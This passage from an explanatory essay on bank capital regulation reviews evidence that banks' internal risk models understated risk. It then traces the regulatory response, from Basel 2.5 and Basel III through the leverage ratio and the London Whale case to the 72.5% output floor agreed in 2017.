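The inference is reasonable but weaker than the findings on defaults. Two loans to the same company have the same chance of default, so something else must explain why one costs more. The lender that charged more may have been more pessimistic about the company, which would make its low reported PD hard to defend. But it may also have had more bargaining power over the customer or stood to recover less if the company failed. Behn and colleagues controlled for the size of the loan, its collateral and whether the bank was the company's main lender, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The comparisons between loans to the same company also rest on only 1,677 observations.

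Actual losses give some support to the higher prices. Initial write-offs were nearly the same, at 0.51% of IRB loans and 0.49% of the others. After banks made later corrections to whole portfolios, losses were between 0.64 and 0.78 percentage points higher on the IRB loans. The loans with lower capital requirements were therefore at least as risky as the others.

Behn and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions over time. In a January 2015 draft, they wrote that the reform had increased banks' overall credit risk. In their 2016 working paper, they put the shortfall in predicted defaults at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, close to the later figures. In their 2022 *Journal of Finance* article, they dropped the claim that the reform made lending riskier and argued that banks "optimized" their requirements and ended up less able to absorb losses. They also left open whether the reform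 did more harm than good. Banks that adopted IRB increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have helped their borrowers but also gave the largest banks a bigger share of the market.

### Evidence from other countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) looked beyond Germany in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, using the 2004 to 2010 annual accounts of 115 banks in 21 countries. All the banks received IRB approval between 2007 and 2010, so the economists could compare each one before and after approval. Approval reduced RWA density by 2.9 percentage points, after allowing for the bank's size, its lending and the state of the economy. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

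A fall of that size does not by itself suggest bias, since Basel II was supposed to give safe loans lower weights. It matters more that the largest falls were at banks with little capital, banks in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and banks whose supervisors had many other IRB banks to watch. Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that failed in the crisis. Before failure, density had risen at banks that were not yet using IRB, as it should if it measures risk. It did not rise at banks using IRB, and it fell at those that were also weakly capitalised. Few of the 115 banks can have failed, so this result should carry less weight than the others.

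Mariathasan and Merrouche tested whether weak banks simply had worse models and found no sign that they did. Weak banks also raised their dividends more than others after approval. Annual accounts do not record individual loans, so even with controls for broad categories of lending, a weak bank might have lowered its density without understating risk, by turning to safer borrowers within a category.

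Syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, avoid this difficulty because every bank in the group rates the same borrower on the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after allowing for each bank's usual level of optimism. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that average PDs could differ between banks by as much as a percentage point. Lowering a company loan's PD from 2% to 1% cuts its risk weight from 115% to 92%, which reduces the capital it needs by a fifth.

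Plosser and Santos found that weak banks' risk estimates were lower and also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. The estimates were therefore less informative about which loans were risky, which would not have happened if the banks had simply subtracted the same amount from every estimate.

American regulators approved their first banks for IRB only in 2014, the year of that earlier version, so many of the American estimates were probably made before such estimates affected any capital requirement. If so, the bias came from habits that banks formed while preparing for IRB, or from a wish to look sound to their supervisors. The German study found the largest errors in the safest loans, where a lower PD saves the most capital, while this study found them in large, risky and opaque syndicated loans, where a low estimate is harder to challenge. Banks' incentives could explain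 either pattern, which makes that explanation harder to disprove.

### Trading losses when capital is low

Trading models are easier to test than loan models because trading results are available every day. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99% value-at-risk (VaR) model should produce 0.63 exceptions (losses larger than VaR) a quarter on average, however much risk the bank takes.

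For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected VaR figures and exceptions from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from a correct model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
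| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole sample | 0.54 |

The models overstated risk in the calm years and badly understated it in the crisis, when capital mattered most, although they look accurate, even slightly cautious, over the whole sample. A bank can make these errors without trying to understate risk if its model relies on recent prices, a weakness of VaR that was known from the start.

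Begley and colleagues looked for a motive by comparing each bank with itself over time, allowing for market conditions that affected every bank in a given quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical change for the sample), the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the sample average. The link was stronger in situations where saving capital is more valuable: at banks with large trading businesses, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

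Banks that lost equity in the crisis may have had bad models that also caused their later exceptions. To address this possibility, Begley and colleagues used the 1996 backtest, in which a fifth exception within a year moves a bank into the yellow zone, bringing extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

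The slightly worse modelling implied by one more exception is not enough to explain that jump, unless the fifth exception tended to come at the start of a turbulent period. Exceptions do cluster in such periods, but the link with low equity remained after Begley and colleagues separately adjusted for earlier exceptions. They also found a likely method of understating risk. A bank's VaR should rise after markets become more volatile, but it rose less at banks with little equity, which may have chosen assumptions that kept recent turbulence out of the estimate.

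In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected details of how banks built their VaR models, including the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history. Each of these choices was associated with systematic differences in reported risk, and banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. Banks could reduce their reported risk without breaking the rules, which permitted a range of methods.

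### When 32 banks rated the same borrowers

Regulators first asked why banks with similar-looking businesses had such different risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) had two parts. The first used confidential data on more than 100 large banks to explain differences in their average risk weights for loans. Up to three-quarters of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned. A bank that holds mostly mortgages, for example, should have a lower average than one that lends mostly to small companies.

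The banks' main reply was that different risk weights mostly reflect different risks. The best support for this is the finding that differences in risk explain up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights. But three-quarters is a maximum, and the rest of the variation reflects the practices of banks and their supervisors.

In the second part, 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions estimated the risk of the same governments, banks and large companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were, especially on loss given default (LGD). The estimates varied least for companies and most for governments.

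The Committee then assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and calculated how the ratio would change if the bank used the median risk weights instead of its own. The ratio changed by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by 1.5 to 2 points in either direction for the most extreme banks. Loans to governments, banks and companies made up about 40% of the average participant's RWA for loans, so a large gap between a bank's risk weights for these loans and the median is enough to produce such a change. For example, if all of a bank's RWA came from loans and 40% of it from these borrowers, raising their weights by half would increase total RWA by 20% and lower a 10% ratio to 8.3%.

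The exercise measured how much banks disagreed, and the median estimate could itself be wrong. If all 32 banks had underestimated a borrower's PD by half, the exercise would have shown no disagreement. The Committee also assumed that each bank treated its other loans to these kinds of borrower as it treated the sample, and it didn't try to decide how much variation was acceptable. Its findings match the German ones in one respect: the models ranked borrowers well, but the level of their estimates was a problem.

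### National rules and scarce defaults

Some of the variation in RWA came from national supervision rather than banks' choices. National authorities interpreted the accord differently, set different floors, and let banks keep different shares of their loans under the standardised approach. The Basel Committee attributed about 3% of the overall variation to floors and 5% to the partial use of the standardised approach. Supervisors also influenced the definition of default and the adjustments for recessions, whose effects are harder to measure. The Committee found no clear regional pattern in most of its analysis, so national supervision can account for only part of the variation. It can't explain the results within Germany, where the banks followed the same national rules.

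Scarce data is a better explanation, at least for safe borrowers. A bank with 1,000 customers whose true PD is 0.10% should expect five defaults in five years, but if defaults are independent there is a 12% chance that it will see two or fewer. Two defaults would suggest a PD of 0.04%. Two or fewer would also be quite normal at a bank whose true PD was 0.05%. Neither bank could tell from its own records which PD was the true one, yet a PD of 0.10% requires about 50% more capital than one of 0.05%. Large banks and rich governments default even more rarely, and any estimate of LGD for a government that has never defaulted is close to guesswork.

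Hinterschweiger and colleagues express the general problem as a formula for a model's average squared error:

- average squared error = bias² + variance

A model's bias is how far its estimates are from the truth on average, and its variance is how much they scatter. If the right risk weight for a loan is 50%, a rulebook that always gives 60% has a bias of 10 percentage points and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. If banks' models average exactly 50% but have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, their mean squared error is 144, which is worse than the rulebook's. A detailed model can therefore measure risk less accurately than a simple one when there is too little data to support the detail, even if the bank is trying to be accurate.

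Scarce data should produce errors in both directions, however, so it does not explain why estimates were too low on average in Germany, or why they were lower at banks that needed capital. It probably made those errors possible, since a bank can more safely choose the low end of a range when nobody has the data to prove it wrong.

Data are less scarce for retail loans, because banks have thousands of customers and see defaults every month. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) extended the work to loans to individuals and to small and medium-sized businesses, using data from 35 banks. The committee found a "reasonable relationship" between the estimates and the outcomes when averaged across those banks, as one would expect if scarce data were a large part of the problem. But in an average, high estimates at a strong bank can offset low estimates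 at a weak one, and the earlier studies had found such differences between banks.

### Did finer risk weights discourage risky lending?

Banks' models can be biased and still improve on the rules they replaced. Basel I applied a single risk weight to home mortgages, which rewarded banks for lending to riskier borrowers, a practice economists call risk shifting. Under IRB, a riskier mortgage requires more capital than a safer one, even if the bank underestimates the risk of both.

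Hinterschweiger and colleagues looked for this effect in Britain and reported that Basel II "may have reduced" banks' incentives to make riskier mortgage loans. They believed theirs was among the first evidence of such a benefit. The finding does not address whether banks held enough capital against the loans they made.

The German results are consistent with this benefit. After 2007 the IRB banks responded to the new risk weights as the reform intended, increasing their lending most to companies with low PDs. But defaults on those loans also exceeded predictions by the largest multiple, so the risk weights were least accurate where the banks expanded most.

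### Error, incentive and intent

Banks can record PDs that are too low without intending to. Suppose three banks assess a company whose true PD is 0.5% and estimate it at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the register records 0.3%. Economists call this the winner's curse. It would explain why the German errors were concentrated in new lending, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. But banks that won loans this way should have charged less than their competitors, and the IRB lenders charged more.

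Alternatively, supervisors may have caused the errors by requiring banks to keep using approved models after conditions had changed. If so, banks with more freedom should have made smaller errors. Under advanced IRB, where banks also estimated loss given default (LGD), risk weights were lower and losses higher than under foundation IRB. This difference was not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons, so it is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out.

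The supervisors who missed these large errors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, each with too few defaults to prove much, whereas Behn and colleagues could combine data from all 45 banks over five years. The German evidence cannot settle whether supervisors were outmatched by the banks or too close to them. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' own models would have fixed the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those as well. They explicitly say they are not accusing banks of fraud.

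It is well established that banks disagree substantially about how risky the same borrowers are, and that banks short of capital tend to report less risk. Studies have found the second pattern in German company loans, syndicated loans, the accounts of banks in 21 countries and trading results, and no single flaw in method would explain all four findings. The amount of missing capital is much less certain. The €34.7 billion figure covers one country in one unusual period, and nobody can safely extend it to other banks.

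The evidence is thinnest on home mortgages, although American banks' trial figures and Northern Rock's accounts both pointed to very large cuts in mortgage risk weights. The German and syndicated-loan studies covered companies, and the 2013 exercise covered governments, banks and large companies. It is also unclear how often the people who produced low estimates knew they were too low. This makes little difference to a bank's creditors, because the bank has the same capital either way. It matters more to supervisors, who can correct an honest error with better data but have to expect a bank that understated risk for its own benefit to do so again in another way.

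## 2009–2013: More capital and a leverage ratio that needs no model

The Basel Committee rewrote its rules between 2009 and 2011, before researchers had published most of their evidence that banks' estimates were biased. It was reacting to crisis losses far larger than the capital banks had held against them. The new rules required banks to hold more and better-quality capital, and added a leverage ratio that is not adjusted for risk. Banks could still use their own models for both trading and loans.

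### Stressed VaR and the charge for default

The first changes, known as Basel 2.5, came in July 2009 and dealt with trading. Most banks' trading losses had been "significantly higher" than their minimum capital requirements, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). The Committee's main remedy was a second value-at-risk figure. A bank still calculated VaR from recent prices, but it also had to work out what its present positions would lose under the price movements of a very bad year, such as 2007–2008. It needed capital for this stressed VaR as well:

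- requirement = (multiplier × average VaR) + (multiplier × average stressed VaR)

Each multiplier was at least three. Under the 1996 rule, a bank with a steady ten-day VaR of 31.6 million needed about 95 million of capital. In a trial of the new rules, stressed VaR averaged 2.6 times ordinary VaR. At that ratio, the same bank would need another 246 million, or 341 million in all. If a calm year then halved its ordinary VaR, the requirement would fall by 14%, compared with 50% under the old rule.

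Basel 2.5 also added an incremental risk charge for defaults and downgrades, which a ten-day VaR largely misses. A bond with a 1% chance of defaulting within a year has about a 0.04% chance of doing so in ten trading days, too small to affect a 99% VaR. Banks calculated the new charge with their own models, using a one-year horizon and the same 99.9% confidence level as the IRB formula.

The Committee was not satisfied that banks could model securitisations, so it imposed fixed charges on most of them, with an exception for some trades linked to company debt. The charges were still low for highly rated securitisations. A bank using IRB needed capital of 1.6% against the most senior AAA slice of a CDO made from mortgage bonds. That would have covered only a small fraction of UBS's eventual loss on its super senior CDOs.

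The trial covered 43 banks in ten countries. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009) reports the increase in their market risk capital requirements, compared where possible with a calm period such as the end of 2006.

| Change | Average increase | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR | 110.8% | 63.2% |
| Incremental risk charge | 102.7% | 60.4% |
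| Charges on repackaged securitisations | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| All changes | 223.7% | 102.0% |

The rows do not add up to the total because different banks reported different items. A few banks with very large increases pulled up the averages, but even the median bank's requirement for market risk doubled. Total capital requirements rose much less, by 11.5% on average and 3.2% at the median bank, because market risk had accounted for only 7.3% of the average bank's requirement.

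Banks used their models to calculate all the new requirements except the fixed charges. If a bank's model left out a risk, its stressed VaR would usually leave it out too. The Committee tried to limit these omissions by making banks justify any factor they used to price a position but omitted from VaR. National authorities were to apply the changes by the end of 2011, and the United States did so in January 2013.

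### What Basel III required

The larger package, Basel III, followed in 2010 and began with the definition of capital. Under the old rules, a bank could report a strong ratio of core capital, or tier 1, while having very little shareholders' money. Before the crisis, many banks' common equity was only 1% to 3% of their RWA after intangible assets and similar items were deducted (Hannoun, 2010, *The Basel III Capital Framework*). Much of the rest of their tier 1 capital consisted of securities that behaved more like debt.

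The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) required tier 1 capital to consist mainly of ordinary shares and retained earnings. It phased out the debt-like securities and required banks to make most deductions from common equity. The minimum for this stricter measure, common equity tier 1 (CET1), was 4.5% of RWA.

The rules added a capital conservation buffer of 2.5% on top of the minimum. A bank could use the buffer to absorb losses, but the further its capital fell, the more of its profits it had to keep. With a CET1 ratio of 6%, it had to retain 60% of its earnings, and with a ratio of 5% it could not pay dividends, buy back shares or award discretionary bonuses. Many banks had kept paying dividends as the crisis developed, partly because each feared that stopping first would look weak. Automatic restrictions made stopping payments less of a sign of weakness. National authorities could add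 up to another 2.5% during a lending boom.

The Committee was still working on a surcharge for the largest banks when it published the package. In 2011 it set it at 1% to 2.5% of RWA, depending on how much damage a bank's failure would do to the rest of the financial system.

Finally, tier 1 capital had to be at least 3% of a bank's total exposure. This leverage ratio counted most promises to lend at their full value, including the 364-day promises that had needed no capital under Basel I. Supervisors were to test it from 2013 to 2017 and make it binding in 2018. The other requirements would come in gradually between 2013 and 2019, so that banks could meet them largely from profits without cutting their lending.

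### One bank under the old and new rules

A hypothetical bank has total assets of 1,000, RWA of 400 and, for simplicity, no off-balance-sheet exposures.

| Requirement | Before Basel III | Basel III with the conservation buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 8 (2% of RWA) | 28 (7%) |
| Tier 1 capital | 16 (4% of RWA) | 34 (8.5%) |
| Total capital | 32 (8% of RWA) | 42 (10.5%) |
| Tier 1 capital under the leverage ratio | None | 30 (3% of total assets) |

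If the bank is among the world's largest, the surcharge adds between 4 and 10 to each of the first three amounts. Total capital rises by less than a third, but common equity rises to three and a half times its old level. Hannoun puts the real increase at roughly sevenfold, because for an average international bank the old 2% equalled only about 1% under the new definition.

The starting point was so low, however, that the new requirement is still small compared with the bank's total assets. Its 28 of common equity is 2.8% of those assets, so a 3% loss on them would wipe it out. The economist Martin Hellwig, who had campaigned for much more capital, wanted 20% to 30% of total assets and no risk weights.

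Basel III also gave banks a stronger reason to report low risk. Under the old rules, a bank that reduced its RWA by 100 could hold 2 less common equity. Under the new rules, it could hold 7 less. Hannoun warned that the tougher requirements might tempt banks to understate their RWA, and he urged supervisors not to rely too heavily on internal models. The package itself kept the IRB approach but raised the correlation in the formula for loans to large financial firms.

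### Why a supervisor might need a rule that ignores the bank's report

The leverage ratio was the only part of the package that limited how much a bank could gain from its models. If the invented bank's models cut its RWA from 400 to 200, its risk-based tier 1 requirement falls from 34 to 17, but it still needs 30 to meet the leverage ratio, so it saves 4 instead of 17. Once its RWA density is below about 35%, lower risk weights no longer reduce the tier 1 capital it needs.

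A 3% leverage ratio would have required Northern Rock to hold £3.4 billion of tier 1 capital in June 2007, when IRB required only £1.5 billion in total capital. The higher requirement would not have stopped lenders from withdrawing their money, a risk Basel III addressed separately through rules on liquid assets and stable funding.

A leverage ratio is useful if models are inaccurate, but Blum argued in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (2008) that it may be needed even if every bank knows its own risk perfectly. In his model, some banks are safe and others risky, and the capital requirement depends on which kind a bank reports itself to be. A risky bank can hold less capital by claiming to be safe. The supervisor may not find out, and if it does, it may not be able to punish the bank enough, because a bank with hardly any capital can't lose much.

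A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a minimum that does not depend on the report changes the bank's choice:

- A risky bank should have capital of 8, and the leverage ratio requires every bank to have at least *L*.
- Each unit of capital costs the bank *c* a year more than deposits do, so lying saves it *c* × (8 − *L*).
- The supervisor catches a lie with probability *q* and takes all the bank's capital, so lying costs the bank *q* × *L* on average.
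- Honesty is at least as profitable as lying if *L* is 8*c* ÷ (*c* + *q*) or more.

If *c* is 10%, the leverage ratio has to be at least this high:

| Chance of catching a lie | Capital that every bank needs |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 2% | 6.7 |

A higher minimum leverage ratio reduces what the bank saves by lying about its risk, increases what it can lose, and makes gambling less attractive. The minimum needs to be higher where the supervisor is weaker. Blum published a version of this argument in January 2007, before the crisis. The argument fits the later finding that risk weights fell most where supervisors had weak legal powers or many banks to watch.

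Berardi and Marcelletti (2017), in *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements*, conclude instead that risk-weighted requirements are enough without a leverage ratio. In their model, the regulator can fine banks for misreporting. But they assume that inspections will uncover the misreporting and that the bank can pay the fine. The pre-commitment plan for trading losses had already run into trouble over whether banks could pay, and the record of bank supervisors before 2008 gave little reason to expect inspections to uncover misreporting.

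Blum's solution can make honest banks hold more capital than their risk requires. If a safe bank needs 3 of capital for its actual risk, a leverage ratio of 4 makes it hold an extra 1, because the supervisor cannot tell it apart from a risky bank.

### Does a leverage ratio push banks towards risk?

The usual objection to a leverage ratio is that it can encourage banks to take more risk. A bank whose only assets are 1,000 of mortgages with a 15% risk weight needs about 13 of tier 1 capital under the risk-based rule, but 30 under the leverage ratio. Since it needs the 30 anyway, it can swap some of those mortgages for riskier company loans, which pay more, without needing more capital.

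This is a real incentive, but risk weights limit it. If the company loans have a 100% weight, the bank can replace almost a quarter of its mortgages before the risk-based requirement also reaches 30. After that, every further swap requires more capital. With a leverage ratio alone, the bank could replace all of them without more capital. The Committee therefore presented the ratio as a supplement to risk weights.

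Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*, found that a low leverage ratio can make banks less stable. In their model, banks under IRB specialise in either safe or risky loans. A 3% leverage ratio leads the safe lenders to take on some risky loans and some of the risky lenders to take on safe ones. Interest rates and total lending hardly change, but more banks now own the supposedly safe loans. If those loans turn out much worse than anyone expected, as subprime mortgages did, more banks fail. At higher leverage ratios, the extra capital usually outweighs this effect, so the result is mainly an argument against setting the ratio too low.

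Later evidence suggests that the shift towards risk is smaller than the gain in safety. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) expected banks constrained by the ratio to take somewhat more risk, but found in both their model and data on European Union banks that the extra capital should more than offset it. According to Finadium's *Bank of England working paper*, banks in Britain subject to a leverage ratio did not increase the riskiness of their assets compared with other banks, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell.

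The objection is stronger when the leverage ratio is high enough to be the main constraint on a bank. In 2013, US regulators proposed a minimum ratio of 5% for the largest banking groups and 6% for their insured banks. A bank trade group complained in the American Banker article *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* that this was twice the Basel level and already affected banks' planning. Regulators eased the rule in 2025.

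### The Collins Amendment

The United States also limited internal models directly. Senator Susan Collins of Maine added a provision to the Dodd–Frank Act, the July 2010 financial reform law. It barred any bank's capital requirement from falling below the level set by the "generally applicable" rules, which were the standard rules for banks that did not use their own loan models.

Under the regulators' 2011 version of the rule, a large bank calculated its capital ratio with its own models and again with the standard risk weights, and had to meet its minimum with the lower of the two. For example, a bank with 44 of capital and RWA of 400 by its own models and 550 by the standard rules reported ratios of 11% and 8%, and the 8% had to meet the minimum. This permanent floor replaced the temporary ones that US regulators had planned for Basel II. It was in force before any American bank won approval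 for IRB, so none could use IRB to go below the standard requirement.

A bank whose capital requirement is set by the standardised calculation gains nothing by understating its default estimates. But because the standardised risk weights are crude, it still has an incentive to choose the riskier loans within each class. The Basel Committee later adopted a looser floor, at 72.5% of the standardised amount.

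The amendment restrained trading models much less. US regulators had required every bank with a large trading business to use VaR since 1996, so VaR was already part of the generally applicable rules. A bank that lowered its VaR reduced its capital requirement under both calculations.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, showed how easily a VaR figure could change. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives in London. Other traders nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

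In late 2011 senior managers had told the office to reduce its RWA, partly because tougher Basel rules were coming. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders instead added new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Staff also looked for models that would produce lower RWA.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised both limits while it finished approving a new VaR model. When the office switched to that model at the end of the month, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back within its limit and let it keep adding to the position.

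JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility in that part of the model. The bank's reviewers had done only limited testing before they approved the model. On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed large losses, went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

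A Senate subcommittee obtained the bank's emails and recorded calls, and in March 2013 it reported that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. It also found that the bank had changed models in ways that made the portfolio look safer. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, had received reports of the breaches and of the new model but had not questioned why measured risk was about to fall so sharply. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk.

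The losses did not endanger JPMorgan, which still made about $21 billion in profit that year. One office's conduct cannot show how common such behaviour was, but the case helps explain how honest error and self-interest can work together. The spreadsheet mistake seems to have been an accident, but the bank had wanted a lower figure, and the people who received one had little reason to look for mistakes. If the error had doubled VaR instead, the traders would probably have had someone check the formula within days.

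### The dog and the frisbee

In August 2012, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England official responsible for financial stability, argued at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that bank regulation had become too complicated to work. His paper *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) takes its title from the way a dog catches a frisbee. The dog runs at a speed that keeps the frisbee at a roughly constant angle in its sight, without solving equations for wind and spin.

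As part of their case, Haldane and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued that detailed models perform poorly when data are scarce. They cite a study of investment strategies in which splitting money equally between assets beat a mathematically optimal portfolio unless the investor had more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years. Basel II usually required five years of default data. It was also 347 pages long, compared with 30 for the 1988 accord. Haldane and Madouros write that regulators had made the system "self-calibrating" by accepting banks' models.

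Mondo Visione's *The Dog And The Frisbee* (2012) summarises tests of which measures would have predicted bank failures in the crisis. The leverage ratio and measures based on share prices did better than risk-weighted ratios and more complicated combinations. Haldane proposed replacing internal models with simpler standardised weights and giving the leverage ratio the same status as the risk-based ratio.

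The test is weaker evidence against complex rules than it seems, because most large banks were still using Basel I's weights for loans before the crisis. The risk-weighted ratio that predicted failure so poorly was therefore partly the product of a very simple rule, which banks had spent almost two decades learning to exploit.

Defenders of risk-sensitive rules can add that banks would learn to exploit a leverage ratio too. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) examined 2006 figures for 76 large banks. Worldwide, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. In North America, where regulators already enforced a leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio did better. This fits the idea that a measure becomes less informative once banks must meet a minimum, although the risks in the two regions may also have differed.

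Buckmann and colleagues found that a regulator using only the leverage ratio would have had to flag every bank below 5% to identify 85% of the banks that failed. By adding a risk-weighted capital ratio and a measure of stable funding, they could lower that threshold to 4.15% and identify the same share with fewer false alarms. They chose the thresholds with hindsight and studied only one crisis, but their result is a good reason to keep both leverage and risk-weighted ratios.

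That is compatible with most of what Haldane proposed, since he wanted to simplify risk weights, not abolish them. It was harder to agree on who should set them. Risk weights can distinguish a government bond from a speculative property loan without relying on a bank's own estimates of their risk, but in 2012 the Basel rules still let large banks supply those estimates.

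## 2013–2021: Limits on the models and the 72.5% output floor

In 2013 the Basel Committee found that some of the variation in banks' risk weights came from the practices of banks and supervisors rather than from differences in what the banks owned. In its next study, of retail loans in 2016, average risk weights on home mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%, according to Arnal and Lannoo. The Committee also recalled that many people had "lost faith" in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the crisis. It responded by ending the use of models for some risks and setting minimum values for banks' estimates of others. The most disputed measure was the output floor, which stops a bank's total RWA from falling below a set share of the total under the standardised approaches.

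### The 2016 proposals

Big companies and other banks default so rarely that even a large lender has few defaults to learn from. In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed, in *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), to stop banks from modelling loans whose risk they could not estimate reliably. According to Management Solutions' *Consultative Document on reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), loans to banks, and to companies in groups with assets above €50 billion, would return to the standardised approach. For other companies in groups with yearly revenue above €200 million, a bank could still estimate the probability of default (PD) but not the loss given default (LGD).

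Where banks could still use models, no estimate could fall below a set minimum. Banks would also have to give data from downturn years a weight of at least one-tenth when they calculated a PD, so that they could no longer rely only on data from good years. The Committee had not set the level of the output floor but suggested between 60% and 90%. The old floor was based on Basel I, which many banks no longer calculated, and countries had applied it inconsistently.

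Stefan Ingves, the Swedish central banker who chaired the Committee, said the measures would "largely retain" internal models (Basel Committee, 2016). The GlobalCapital comment article *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* disagreed. It argued that supervisors could already reject a bad model and that the leverage ratio limited the damage from any they missed. It added that a high floor would leave banks little reason to pay for modelling. That was a fair criticism of a 90% floor, under which a model could save a bank at most a tenth of the standardised requirement, but a 60% floor would have let it save up to four-tenths.

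### Seventy or seventy-five per cent

European banks had the most to lose from an output floor, because they used internal models widely and kept most of their mortgages until borrowers repaid them. The European Banking Federation's *EBF letter to the Basel Committee* (2016) opposed any floor. It argued that the leverage ratio was already a backstop, that European supervisors were reviewing banks' models, and that a floor would favour American banks. Finance Finland's *Basel IV Joint Position Paper* (2016) predicted that even a 60% floor would raise capital requirements very substantially for Nordic and Dutch banks.

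An output floor would have cost American banks little, mainly because the Collins Amendment already held them to a stricter floor of 100% of the standardised requirement.

European governments argued the banks' case. In September 2016 Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU commissioner for financial services, said a standardised floor was not "an essential part of the framework", according to The Himalayan Times' *Planned global banking rules not balanced, need changes* (2016). The Federal Reserve wanted a strict floor to stop banks from gaming the rules. The Committee missed its end-of-2016 deadline.

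Ingves then proposed a floor that would start at 45% and rise to 75%. François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Bank of France, called 75% unacceptable because the standardised approach would then determine the capital requirements of half of international banks. German officials had been leaning towards a deal, but in June 2017 Germany sided with France. Bloomberg's *Global Bank-Capital Talks Falter as Germany Hardens Dissent* (2017) reports that one reason was the US Treasury's recent recommendation to delay two standards the Committee had already completed. By then the Europeans wanted 70% and the Americans 75%, according to Agence Europe's *Finalisation of Basel III regulations*.

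In October the negotiators compromised on a floor of 72.5%, midway between their positions. An analyst quoted in BusinessMirror's *Regulators seek Washington breakthrough in Basel talks* estimated that this would raise the RWA of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%, compared with 17% for a floor of 75%. In *Basel heading for ‘rotten’ compromise, warns EU lawmaker*, Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, called the compromise "rotten". Canepa (2017), in *Germany reluctantly backs compromise on new global bank rules*, reported that Andreas Dombret, who represented Germany's central bank in the talks, also disliked it but said that 2.5 percentage points would not justify a failure.

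The Committee's oversight body approved the deal on 7 December 2017. According to BaFin (2017), Germany's financial supervisor, the German negotiators had also secured better treatment for property lending in markets where banks could show that losses had been small. The 72.5% floor was the midpoint between two bargaining positions, not an estimate of how far banks' models understated risk.

### What the agreement did to loan models

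For several kinds of loan, the final rules were milder than the 2016 proposals. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) sets out the methods banks could still use.

| | Proposal, March 2016 | Agreement, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks and other financial firms | Standardised approach only | No advanced IRB; foundation IRB allowed |
| Loans to the largest companies | Standardised approach only (group assets above €50 billion) | No advanced IRB; foundation IRB allowed |
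| Loans to other large companies | No advanced IRB if group revenue exceeds €200 million | No advanced IRB if group revenue exceeds €500 million |
| Shares that a bank holds as investments | Standardised approach only | Standardised approach only |
| Minimum PD, most loans | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Minimum LGD, unsecured company loan | 25% | 25% |
| Minimum LGD, home mortgage | 10% | 5% |
| Output floor | 60–90% | 72.5% |

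Losing advanced IRB could raise a bank's capital requirement considerably. Under advanced IRB, a loan to a large company with a PD of 1% and an estimated LGD of 30% had a risk weight of 62%. Under foundation IRB, the bank has to use the rulebook's LGD, which the agreement lowered from 45% to 40% for ordinary unsecured company loans. With an LGD of 40%, the same loan has a risk weight of 82%, and its capital requirement is a third higher.

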